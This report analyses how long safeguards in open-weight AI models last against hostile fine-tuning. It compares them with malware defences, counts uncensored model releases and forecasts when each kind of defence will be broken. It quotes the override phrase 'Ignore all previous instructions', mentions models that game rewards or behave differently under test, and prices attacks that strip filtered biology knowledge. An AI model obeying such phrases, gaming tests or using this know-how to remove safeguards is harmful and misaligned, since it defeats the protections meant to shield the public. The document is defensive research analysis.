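Moonshot said it didn't want its open release to push the limits of hacking ability, and it reported that K3.1 Pro scored lower than a rival open model. But K3.1 Pro's 81% is its score before any hostile fine-tuning. An attacker could try to gain the remaining 9.5 points by fine-tuning it on hacking material, and would be starting with a model that already solves most of the tasks.

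### Testing before release

Developers can test whether removed knowledge will stay out of an open-weight model by attacking the model before they publish it. Casper and colleagues checked which safety measures developers had described in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video generators. They picked the language models in October 2025, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads. The ten included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

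Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, against hostile fine-tuning, and it published the results in a separate paper. The August 2026 version of the review still describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have been tested this way. None of the reports mentioned training for tamper resistance. Six of the ten language-model developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but some wrote only a few sentences about it, and some were describing data for later safety training rather than filtering of the original training text.

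These counts cover what developers published, and some may have kept tests private. If a model has no published test, neither its users nor outside researchers know whether fine-tuning would restore its missing knowledge until one of them tries it.

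## Do fine-tuning defences share the features that made malware defences last?

Data filtering shares more of the six features than cloaking, tamper-resistant training or unlearning does. But nobody can change any of these defences after release, and signature scanning stayed useful for more than thirty years because it changed constantly.

The table scores each defence. The row on side effects covers damage to ordinary use, such as visible marks on a painting or a model that gets worse at maths. This is the nearest equivalent to false alarms, which AI defences don't raise.

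| Feature | Cloaking | Tamper-resistant training | Unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on an attacker's constraint | No | Partly | No | Yes for facts, less for skills |
| Defender can change it after attackers respond | No | No | No | No |
| Attackers can't test against it freely | No | No | No | No |
| Evasion costs more than repair | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Side effects are tolerable | Partly | Mostly not | Partly | Yes |
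| One of several independent defences | No | Little evidence | Partly | Partly |

Some of these judgements are open to dispute. Tamper-resistant training rests partly on a constraint, because the attacker needs a model that still works, and self-destruction methods try to exploit that need. But attackers have made most defended models harmful without much loss of ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and the self-destruction method SEAM, and found that simple attacks worked against such defences.

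Unlearning scores worse because the knowledge is usually still in the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, so the attackers didn't have to supply the missing facts. Cloaking doesn't rely on any constraint either, since a trainer loses nothing by switching to a newer face-recognition or image model.

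Glaze's developers might object that they do update their tool, but no update reaches the pictures that a forger already has.

Evasion and repair are harder to compare for data filtering, because the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried didn't restore the missing biology knowledge, and how much training full recovery would take is unknown. But repairing a faulty filter means training the model again. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens and attacked with 300 million, so an attacker could use a thousand times as much text as they did and still do less training than the developer.

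Filtering gets the best score for side effects because O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, whereas the corrected version of TAR could barely do school maths. However, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago suggests that a filtered model could be "naive" and fail to notice when somebody is using it maliciously, according to a Financial Times investigation republished as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

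An artist can use both Glaze and Nightshade, but the two aren't fully independent, because LightShed worked against both. Filtering and circuit breaking covered different weaknesses, but the combination failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the filtered-out information in the prompt.

The evidence is best for two features, resting on a constraint and being able to update, so simply counting the favourable scores would be misleading. Of the four defences, only filtering rests much on a constraint, and none can be updated.

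### Who gets to respond last

An antivirus company can respond after it has seen the malware. Haq and colleagues found that detection of the samples they followed rose over the first month, even though the files hadn't changed. The safeguard in an open-weight model stays fixed after release, while attackers can keep adapting to it.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can update the safety filters, monitor the model's use, cut off a customer or shut the model down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. None of these measures affects a copy already downloaded, so removing that copy's safeguard can become easier over time but not harder. The developer can release a better-protected successor, but an attacker has no reason to switch unless the new model is also more capable.

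The developer may not even find out that the safeguard has failed. Antivirus companies constantly collect new malware from customers and from each other, but people run open-weight models on their own computers. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that this makes it difficult to get a full picture of how people use the models.

Cloaking also fits the malware record, but with the roles swapped. The owner of a cloaked picture is like someone who has released malware. They no longer control the file, and it works only if a stranger's classifier misreads it. The trainer is like the antivirus company, and gets a better classifier every year or so. Cloaked pictures therefore lose their protection over time, much as old malware becomes easier to detect.

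### Missing knowledge as a constraint

Just as ransomware has to lock files, a model can't provide a fact that was filtered out of its training data and can't be derived from the rest. Even an attacker with the weights and unlimited computing power has to get that fact from somewhere else. Tamper-resistant training is different because an attacker may need only more fine-tuning steps to defeat it.

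This constraint is weaker than the one on ransomware, though. Developers collect much of their training text from public sources, so an attacker can probably find many of the removed documents again. Ransomware must also lock the files of every new victim, whereas one person could restore a model's missing knowledge once and publish the result for everyone else. Filtering therefore protects a model only until someone with the right documents and enough skill is willing to share the new weights. People may be more reluctant to share a model trained on weapons biology than one that has merely stopped refusing requests, but there is no record yet to show whether they are.

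The constraint is also weaker for skills like hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to that year's report, describes evidence that filtering protects open models more robustly, but concludes that protections for such models are immature overall.

### What Williams-King and colleagues took from cybersecurity

In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues compared the safety of language models with several old problems in computer security. They drew six lessons.

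| Problem in computer security | Similar problem in AI | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, where an attacker's input overwrites part of a running program | Prompts that override the developer's instructions | Keep instructions separate from data |
| Software flaws that defenders don't know about | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals | Defenders fall behind if attacks are much cheaper than defences |
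| Internet routing, designed without much thought for security | Safety training added to a finished model | Security added late leaves gaps |
| Network operators who announce false routes | Models that earn a reward without doing what their developers wanted | Verify results when the participants may have other goals |
| Malware that behaves well on an analyst's test machine | Models that behave differently when tested | A good test result doesn't guarantee good behaviour later |
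| Spacecraft software | AI that could cause a catastrophe | Use mathematical proof where failure would be disastrous |

They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design safety in from the start, preferably with mathematical guarantees, instead of patching each new attack. Their reasons are that jailbreaks are easy to create and that ordinary language gives attackers enormous freedom.

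The paper reports how long one attack worked, though it doesn't estimate how long any defence will last. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI ran those models on its own servers and could have changed them at any time, so being able to update a defence doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

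Most of the paper's cases concern prompts and memory errors. None involves an attacker who fine-tunes a model, and the only malware example is software that checks whether it is running on a test machine. Still, the paper's lessons about cost and about adding security late both apply directly to fine-tuning. The second applies because filtering is the only defence that takes effect before the model has learned anything.

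The history of memory errors also favours filtering. Williams-King and colleagues write that decades of work on protecting programs in languages such as C had little success, and that the lasting solutions were to prove the code correct or to use languages that don't allow such errors. Filtering similarly tries to avoid creating what would need protecting.

Some of their other proposals would be less useful for open weights. They suggest, for example, that simple code could check a proof that an AI's proposed action is harmless. A company could run such a checker alongside its own model, but someone with a private copy could run it without the checker.

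### The attacker owns the copy

A malware scanner checks a stranger's file on a machine that the defender's customer controls, whereas a safeguard in open weights has to work on the attacker's own machine. This is a serious objection to using malware as a guide, and it suggests that a forecast based on malware will overestimate how long safeguards in open-weight models will last.

Malware authors who had tested privately against a scanner still had to get past the victim's copy, which might have been updated since, but somebody who has removed a model's refusals has nothing left to get past. The closest malware evidence therefore comes from products that testers froze and disconnected. Even those products had an advantage over fine-tuning defences, because the malware in the tests wasn't necessarily written by someone who had that exact version.

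Williams-King and colleagues mention a similar point from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking AI defences. He suggested that protecting image classifiers may have been too hard because researchers assumed the attacker had full access to the model. Anyone who downloads open weights has that access.

The objection is weaker against filtering, because owning a model doesn't give the attacker knowledge that the model lacks. It is also weak against cloaking, because the trainer checks a stranger's file on its own machines, as an antivirus company does.

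### Who attacks open models, and how soon

Many people write malware, and many of them make money from it. Most published breaks of AI defences come from researchers, but plenty of people outside research also remove safeguards from open models. A shortage of attackers is therefore unlikely to make AI defences last longer in practice than they do in the laboratory.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They came from at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which published only one. An average of about 89 new models appeared each month until November 2025, when a free tool that needed only one command became popular. After that, the average was about 338 a month.

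Two earlier counts also found rapid growth. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models, and the number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 collections of altered model files, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Differences in what counts as one model probably explain much of the difference between the counts. The 10a Labs total rises to 12,360 if repackaged copies and related material are included.

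Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models. They complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

Nobody appears to have systematically measured how soon altered copies follow a model's release, but individual reports suggest hours or days. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. According to a blog post by the company Engenious, an altered copy of Qwen3.8-27B appeared the day after Alibaba released the model's weights on 14 August 2026, and had 4,285 downloads by 17 August. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by a counterterrorism centre at West Point, reports that even large open models have lost their safeguards within days.

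These examples are probably faster than average, because slow removals don't make news. Sokhansanj's evidence is broader but vaguer. Jumps in the number of altered models seem to follow major releases, which he takes as a sign that some people have a routine for adapting each new model.

Some of this activity is commercial or criminal. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using altered models and used a language model to classify them. It labelled 25% as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy. At least one company sells access to altered models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

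Almost all the evidence concerns models with ordinary refusal training, so it doesn't show that anyone outside research has attacked TAR or tried to restore filtered biology knowledge. Few popular models have had such protection. One possible sign of resistance is that the share of altered models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but people may instead have lost interest in Phi. If a developer put a new defence on a model that many people wanted, the same community would have good reason to attack it. The time academic defences have survived is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how long they would last on a popular model.

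### Why antivirus stayed useful

Malware authors have evaded antivirus software for decades, and people still use it. A model safeguard might also be worth having even if attackers regularly remove it.

Antivirus stayed useful because vendors kept updating it and most malware authors never used the best evasion techniques available. An open-weight developer can't update the safeguard in a released model, and people with no skill can download models that the most skilled have already altered. According to 10a Labs, other accounts repackage each original altered model 2.4 times on average, usually in smaller formats that run on home computers. After the study, one account with 936 of these repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies remained elsewhere.

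Virus writers shared their work too, but shared code such as the Mutation Engine gave scanners a single thing to look for. Attackers who fine-tune models on their own computers can share their work without this drawback, because nobody scans those models.

However, most people don't look for altered models. All the altered models in Sokhansanj's study together had only slightly more downloads than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unaltered model with 38.4 million. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, but the comparison suggests that ordinary safeguards still apply to most use of open models. Those safeguards can discourage somebody who asks a dangerous question on impulse.

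In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They got past every filter they tested, but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The comparison with antivirus offers little reassurance about the few people with the motive to seek out an altered model.

### Broken defences for image classifiers and chatbots

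A forecast could also draw on the history of defences that protect AI models against misleading inputs. Researchers have published these defences for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken them. The inputs are usually pictures with changes too small to notice, which make an image classifier give the wrong answer, or prompts that make a chatbot ignore its rules.

Three large evaluations cover much of this record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested image-classifier defences that a leading conference had just accepted. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested later ones from three conferences. Nasr and colleagues tested chatbot defences.

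| Evaluation | Defences tested | Broken | Age when broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | 3 days after acceptance |
| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 | 13 | Up to about 2 years |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 12 | 12 | About 3 to 20 months |

The three-day figure comes from a March 2018 article carried by Zeus News and counts from the day the conference announced its selection, though the papers may have been public for longer. In total, the evaluators at least partly broke 32 of 34 defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that got past all eight defences it tested.

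The developers' own tests were a poor guide to these results. Developers tested almost none of their classifier defences against attacks designed specifically for them in 2017 and nearly all of them in 2020, yet Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, using only known techniques. For most of the chatbot defences, developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate was above 90% for most of them.

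An evaluation that broke nothing would probably attract less attention, so the published failure rate may be somewhat too high. But Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before they knew the results, and reported on all of them. The delays are less reliable than the failure rate, because they depend partly on when a few specialists tested each defence. Carlini, for example, co-wrote all three evaluations and the 2024 re-test of RepNoise and TAR.

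The two defences that Athalye and colleagues didn't break both used adversarial training, which means training the model on misleading pictures that its developers create along the way. The better-known one got only 47% of pictures right under attack, but its developers hadn't claimed more. Athalye and colleagues left out two other defences that had mathematical guarantees.

TAR and PATCHER apply much the same idea to fine-tuning, but they may not last as long. Nasr and colleagues warn that such training protects only against the kind of attack that the developer includes. In the image tests, an attacker could change a picture only by a small fixed amount, so the developer could train against attacks of the full permitted size. An attacker with open weights can keep training for as long as they like, and no developer can simulate that in full.

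### Which record fits which defence

The record of classifier and chatbot defences is a better guide to tamper-resistant training than the malware record. With tamper-resistant training, as with those defences, researchers publish a trained model and claim that it withstands certain attacks, and other researchers test the claim with full or nearly full access to the model. RepNoise and TAR lasted four to seven months, well within the range of delays in the table. Malware defence has no close equivalent, because even a frozen scanner isn't part of the program the attacker wants to use.

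Later attacks have also regularly broken published unlearning defences, according to Nasr and colleagues, who cite six papers as evidence.

A forecast for cloaking needs both the classifier record and the malware record. Cloaks use the same kind of small image change that classifier researchers study, and the best-known tools lasted 5 to 20 months, so the classifier record is a reasonable guide to when a cloak will first be publicly broken. The malware record is a better guide to how long pictures already online will stay protected, because they face one new model after another, just as an old virus faces updated scanners.

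The malware record is more useful for data filtering, particularly the record of the monotonic classifier that Incer and colleagues trained in 2013. Like data filtering, the classifier relied on something that attackers couldn't easily supply or remove. Its guarantee held for the malware it detected, but without updates it caught a smaller share as different malware appeared. A filtered model could age in a similar way if attackers find other routes to the same ability, even though the missing facts stay missing.

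The comparison is still loose. A filter has no mathematical guarantee, and neither record includes a defence that failed because the system it protected had become better at reasoning, which is one of the ways Casper and colleagues think filtering could fail.

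## How long should each kind of defence be expected to last?

By the end of November 2026, researchers had publicly broken eight of the eleven AI defences in the table below, each within 20 months of its publication. A forecast of how long a new defence will last can start from that record, or from an estimate of what an attack costs today and when a given attacker will be able to afford it.

### Counting the months to a first public break

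| Defence | Published | First public break | Months unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 |
| RMU | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 |
| LowKey | January 2021 | June 2021 | 5 |
| PATCHER | June 2026 | None known | More than 5 |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 |
| Token-level filtering | January 2026 | None known | More than 10 |
| Unlearnable examples | January 2021 | During 2021 | 11 at most |
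| Deep Ignorance filtering | August 2025 | Disputed | More than 15 |
| Fawkes | February 2020 | June 2021 | 16 |
| Glaze | February 2023 | June 2024 | 16 |
| Nightshade | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |

RMU's entry ends when people recovered the knowledge with hand-written prompts, because its developers never claimed it would survive fine-tuning. Token-level filtering, from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removes individual words and word fragments from the training text instead of whole documents.

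The table treats the Deep Ignorance filter as unbroken, though this is debatable. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues found a way to rewrite the filtered model's weights, using little compute, that left its answers unchanged but made it learn faster. After a short attack using WMDP biology questions, the rewritten model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On questions it hadn't trained on, it scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. But some of the gain may come from test-taking tricks, such as choosing the longest answer. The original claim also concerned training on biology documents, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own runs and budget.

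We can't simply average the last column, because three of the defences might last much longer than they have so far. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that we know only that the lifespan exceeds the time observed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles this by counting each case for as long as it was under observation:

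$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

$S(t)$ is the estimated share of defences that last longer than $t$ months. For each month $t_i$ in which at least one defence broke, $d_i$ is the number that broke and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted until then and were still under observation.

| Month | Still under observation ($n$) | Broken ($d$) | Share surviving beyond this month |
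|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 73% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 62% |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In month 5, for example, two of ten defences broke, so the estimate is 91% multiplied by 8/10, or 73%. PATCHER then leaves the calculation because nobody has observed it for longer. Adding defences published since August 2026, such as BECON, would not change the estimates, because they are younger than TAR was when it broke.

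The estimated median lifespan is 11 months, but eleven cases are too few for a precise figure. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 18% to 82% for the share surviving beyond month 11. We know only the year in which researchers broke unlearnable examples, and leaving that case out raises the median to 16 months. Counting the result from Rosati and colleagues as a break leaves the median at 11 months. The share surviving is 0% at month 20 only because Nightshade, the longest-lasting case, had broken by then.

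The cases aren't independent either. One paper broke both Fawkes and LowKey, and another, by Qi and colleagues, broke both RepNoise and TAR. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because the developers had stated clearly which attacks each defence covered and what would count as failure. A defence with vaguer claims is harder to refute, so it might appear to last longer in a table like this without being any stronger.

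Some defences have also been tested far more than others. TAR's developers attacked it in 28 ways before other researchers re-tested it. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 versions of each attack on each model. Their software can also test filtered models, but they concentrated on refusals. The table leaves out thirteen of the fifteen methods that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, because the survey gives only years, and some of those are conference dates. For instance, the survey lists TAR under 2025, but Qi and colleagues had already broken it by then.

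The calculation also assumes that unbroken defences are as likely to last as others that reached the same age. This is doubtful for data filtering, which accounts for two of the three unbroken cases and relies on a different constraint from cloaking or tamper-resistant training.

### What the falling price of an attack implies

If undoing a safeguard costs $C$ today and that cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year, an attacker with a budget $B$ can afford it after $T=\ln(C/B)/\ln g$ years. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum sets $g$ at 1.4 if only hardware improves. Better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year, which raises $g$ to 4.2.

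| | Price falls 1.4 times a year | Price falls 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a $100,000 attack to reach $10,000 | 6.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years | $27,000 | $741,000 |

The faster rate probably overstates how quickly an existing safeguard gets cheaper to remove. It measures how quickly the cost of training a new model to a given standard falls, and part of that fall comes from better model designs. Someone attacking a 2026 model in 2029 can use better fine-tuning methods, but the model still has its 2026 design.

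The faster rate fits the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. That cost limits what any safeguard can achieve. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* excludes attackers who spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because they could train their own model without safeguards. The forum post uses Evo 2 as an example, a model of genetic sequences with 40 billion weights that cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate, the formula gives this cost as $100,000 after just over three years and $10,000 after just under five. At the slower rate, it takes almost 14 years to reach $100,000.

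The post describes these calculations as rough. Progress in training methods tends to come in jumps, and the tests of dangerous knowledge are only proxies. The model also treats a safeguard as failing at one moment, although dangerous ability comes back gradually. A group that can afford to make and test a biological weapon may also not be deterred by another $10,000.

The post starts from an estimate of about $200 for the longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts a single run at about $50. The gap probably comes from different readings of the original paper, which reports 17 hours on two chips. That would cost $170 at $5 per chip-hour, but Maiwald and colleagues take it to cover all four runs. They also assume that the attacker already has suitable training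 text. Neither figure is a firm price for undoing the filter, because the original attacks did not achieve full recovery and an attack like the one from Rosati and colleagues might recover more for less money.

An attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing can afford the attack on a model of this size, whether it costs $50 or $200. For the attack to stay beyond that budget for three years, it would have to cost about 140 times the post's estimate at the slower rate, or about 3,700 times at the faster rate.

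### Whether larger models are harder to attack

The most dangerous models may be much larger than the 7 billion weights in that example. The forum post assumes that the cost grows with size according to

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k,$$

where $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ weights, and $N$ is the size of the new model. If $k$ is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack. If $k$ is 2, it costs a hundred times as much.

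The table gives the smallest $k$ that would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, starting from $200 at 7 billion weights.

| Model size | Price falls 1.4 times a year | Price falls 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 trillion | 0.8 | 1.4 |

When the post appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of $k$ but suspected $k$ might be below 1, because larger models learn more from each example and could reconstruct missing knowledge from related material.

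Maiwald and colleagues have since measured the cost of undoing data filtering in protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data until they matched unfiltered models. For one group of viruses, this took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights and 14 to 24 at 3 billion, where an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations. The model was 20 times as large and the attack cost 32 to 83 times as much, so

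$$k=\frac{\ln(\text{cost ratio})}{\ln(\text{size ratio})}$$

comes to between 1.2 and 1.5.

Larger models needed more data to recover, although Maiwald and colleagues had also expected them to need less. They improved faster with each step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The resources needed for recovery may grow more slowly as models get larger, however. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the same calculation gives a $k$ of only 0.7 to 1.2. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and checked the largest at only four points during recovery.

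The researchers estimate that recovery would cost only $47 to $79, even for a model with 3 billion weights. When they trained the recovered and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost identically. The attack made the recovered model slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Results vary more for language models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. It also made occasional updates during training that pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed documents. The paper measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's prediction error on such text down to that of an unfiltered model.

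| Defence | Tokens needed, smallest model | Tokens needed, largest model | Estimated $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

The last column assumes that the price of processing a token rises in proportion to model size, so a $k$ of 1 means an attacker needs the same amount of text at every size. The figures for token filtering and DETER are less reliable than the others because Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for the largest model.

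DETER made the largest model 20 times as hard to attack as filtering alone. But the attack would still have cost only about four cents, based on the standard estimate of six calculations per weight per token and the chip price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. This is far less than the $200 for Deep Ignorance, even allowing for the difference in size. One likely reason is that predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model is much easier than answering specialist questions. After the models reached that threshold, DETER's largest model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtered documents. The starting cost $C_0$ therefore depends heavily on what a researcher counts as recovery.

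Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Their largest, with 1.8 billion weights, did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. But this measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it would be to teach. Their fine-tuning attack took a smaller share of the original training computation on larger models. Token filtering still held up better than RMU, which an attacker could undo with a thirteenth as many tokens at the largest size.

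If $k$ is between 0.9 and 1.5 and the $200 starting point is right, undoing a filter in a model with 700 billion weights would cost between about $13,000 and $200,000. The cost would stay above $10,000 for between eight months and nine years at the slower rate, or between two months and two years at the faster one. These ranges extrapolate from measurements of models with at most 3 billion weights to one more than 200 times as large. They are too wide for a precise forecast, but they suggest that developers should put these safeguards on their largest models first.

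### When an unprotected model is just as good

The cost of undoing a safeguard stops mattering once the attacker can download an equally capable model without one. For an attacker with a given budget, the useful life of the protection is

$$L=\min(T_{\text{cost}},\,T_{\text{rival}}),$$

where $T_{\text{cost}}$ is the time until the attacker can afford to undo it and $T_{\text{rival}}$ is the time until such a model appears.

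Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones give a rough idea of $T_{\text{rival}}$. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 of 6 to 12 months. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the gap at less than a year and reported that it had shortened. If a company released a protected open model as capable as the best closed ones, other open models might catch up within 6 to 12 months. A safeguard that would cost $1 million to remove would then be of little use after the first year, unless the other models had similar safeguards.

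By this measure, protecting a model gains no time if existing open models are at least as good. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower on Moonshot's hacking test than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, so an attacker had little reason to restore what Moonshot had removed. But the estimates of the gap describe general ability, and an unusual biological model might take longer to match.

Filtering would last longer by this measure if every major developer did it, since one developer with a comparable model and no safeguard is enough to undo the others' work. The forum post asks what could lead them all to filter.

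### When AI does part of the attacker's work

All eight breaks in the table happened before July 2025, and AI has become much better at this kind of research since. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to be secure even against quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

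The two years HAWK went unbroken were therefore weaker evidence of its strength than they seemed. The same is true of a fine-tuning defence that has survived only because few specialists have had time to attack it. An AI model could try many variations on a known attack, and tests on small models cost little, so a researcher would soon see which ones worked. If AI agents also take over the engineering, as predicted in the forum post, a safeguard will have to rely mainly on the attacker's computing costs.

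We can't infer from one success in cryptography how much sooner fine-tuning defences will fail, though. HAWK's weakness was mathematical, and finding it still cost far more than any of the fine-tuning attacks priced above. Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses, but they have to finish before release, while attackers can use every better model that comes out afterwards.

### Forecasts

The ranges and confidence levels below are this report's estimates. Each range gives the time from publication to first public break for a defence published in December 2026, assuming that independent researchers seriously try to break it. A confidence level of 70% means that the first break should fall within the range for about seven in ten such defences.

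| Defence | Expected lifespan | Confidence | What would refute the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cloaking | 3 to 15 months | 70% | A widely used cloak still works after two years against new models and trainers who know about it |
| Tamper-resistant training | 1 to 12 months | 75% | A capable model keeps its safeguard through a year of varied outside attacks, each costing up to $10,000 |
| Unlearning | 0 to 6 months | 80% | After a year of outside attacks, no test recovers facts that the model learned in its original training |
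| Data filtering, specialist facts in language models | 9 to 30 months | 50% | Outside researchers cheaply restore the facts within six months, or fail after three years of well-funded attempts |
| Data filtering, skills such as hacking | 0 to 6 months | 65% | A strong programming model trained without hacking material still fails most hacking tasks after a year of hostile fine-tuning |

The best-known cloaks lasted 5 to 20 months. The forecast range for new cloaks is somewhat shorter because ordinary image generators can now remove several kinds of cloak and AI can help look for attacks.

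RepNoise lasted seven months and TAR four, but other tamper-resistant methods went untested for longer, so the forecast's upper limit is a year. The forecast doesn't cover methods that nobody tests, which could go unbroken for much longer. Unlearning has the shortest range among the defences for specific knowledge, because most methods leave the facts in the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

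The estimate for filtered facts is the least certain. Deep Ignorance has lasted more than 15 months, or 14 if the result from Rosati and colleagues counts as a break, and no other filter for a language model has had comparable tests. The range doesn't apply to models of proteins or genomes, where filtering looks weaker. Evo 2's developers, who described the model in February 2025, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. That October, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that it was unclear how well such filtering works against somebody willing to fine-tune. Maiwald and colleagues cite a November test in which fine-tuning on the missing viruses improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, the test can't show how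 much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

For skills such as hacking, the range of expected lifetimes starts at zero because a model may never lose the ability, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests. That model probably inherited some knowledge from its predecessor, so the case that could refute this estimate is a model trained from the start without hacking material.

These are forecasts of when somebody will show that a defence can fail, which may be long before or after a particular attacker can afford to exploit it. For filtered models with up to 7 billion weights, the computing for every attack priced here cost $200 or less. An attacker with $10,000, the right data and the skill to use it could already carry them out.

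### What a few months are worth

A safeguard that fails after nine months can still be useful if people spend those months preparing other protections. Suppose a new open model could help criminals find flaws in software, and the owners of the most important programs need 24 months to find and fix those flaws. A safeguard that lasts nine months would reduce the time the programs are exposed from up to 24 months to up to 15. The benefit is smaller if attackers can use another model, or if the owners delay repairs because they trust the safeguard.

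The forum post describes safeguards for open-weight models as a way to gain time, and gives three years as an example of how much might be needed. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat a model's training as one of several layers of protection, the last of which is society's ability to resist and recover from harm. That last layer is especially important for open-weight models because users can switch off any separate filters or monitoring.

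Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data needed to restore a dangerous ability. Their results are some evidence that this could help, because models generally needed data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so restrictions might work better for new data or for subjects where less has been published.

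Every range in the forecast ends below three years. If the other protections will take that long to put in place, a developer who relies on one of these defences would need that work to be well under way before releasing the weights.
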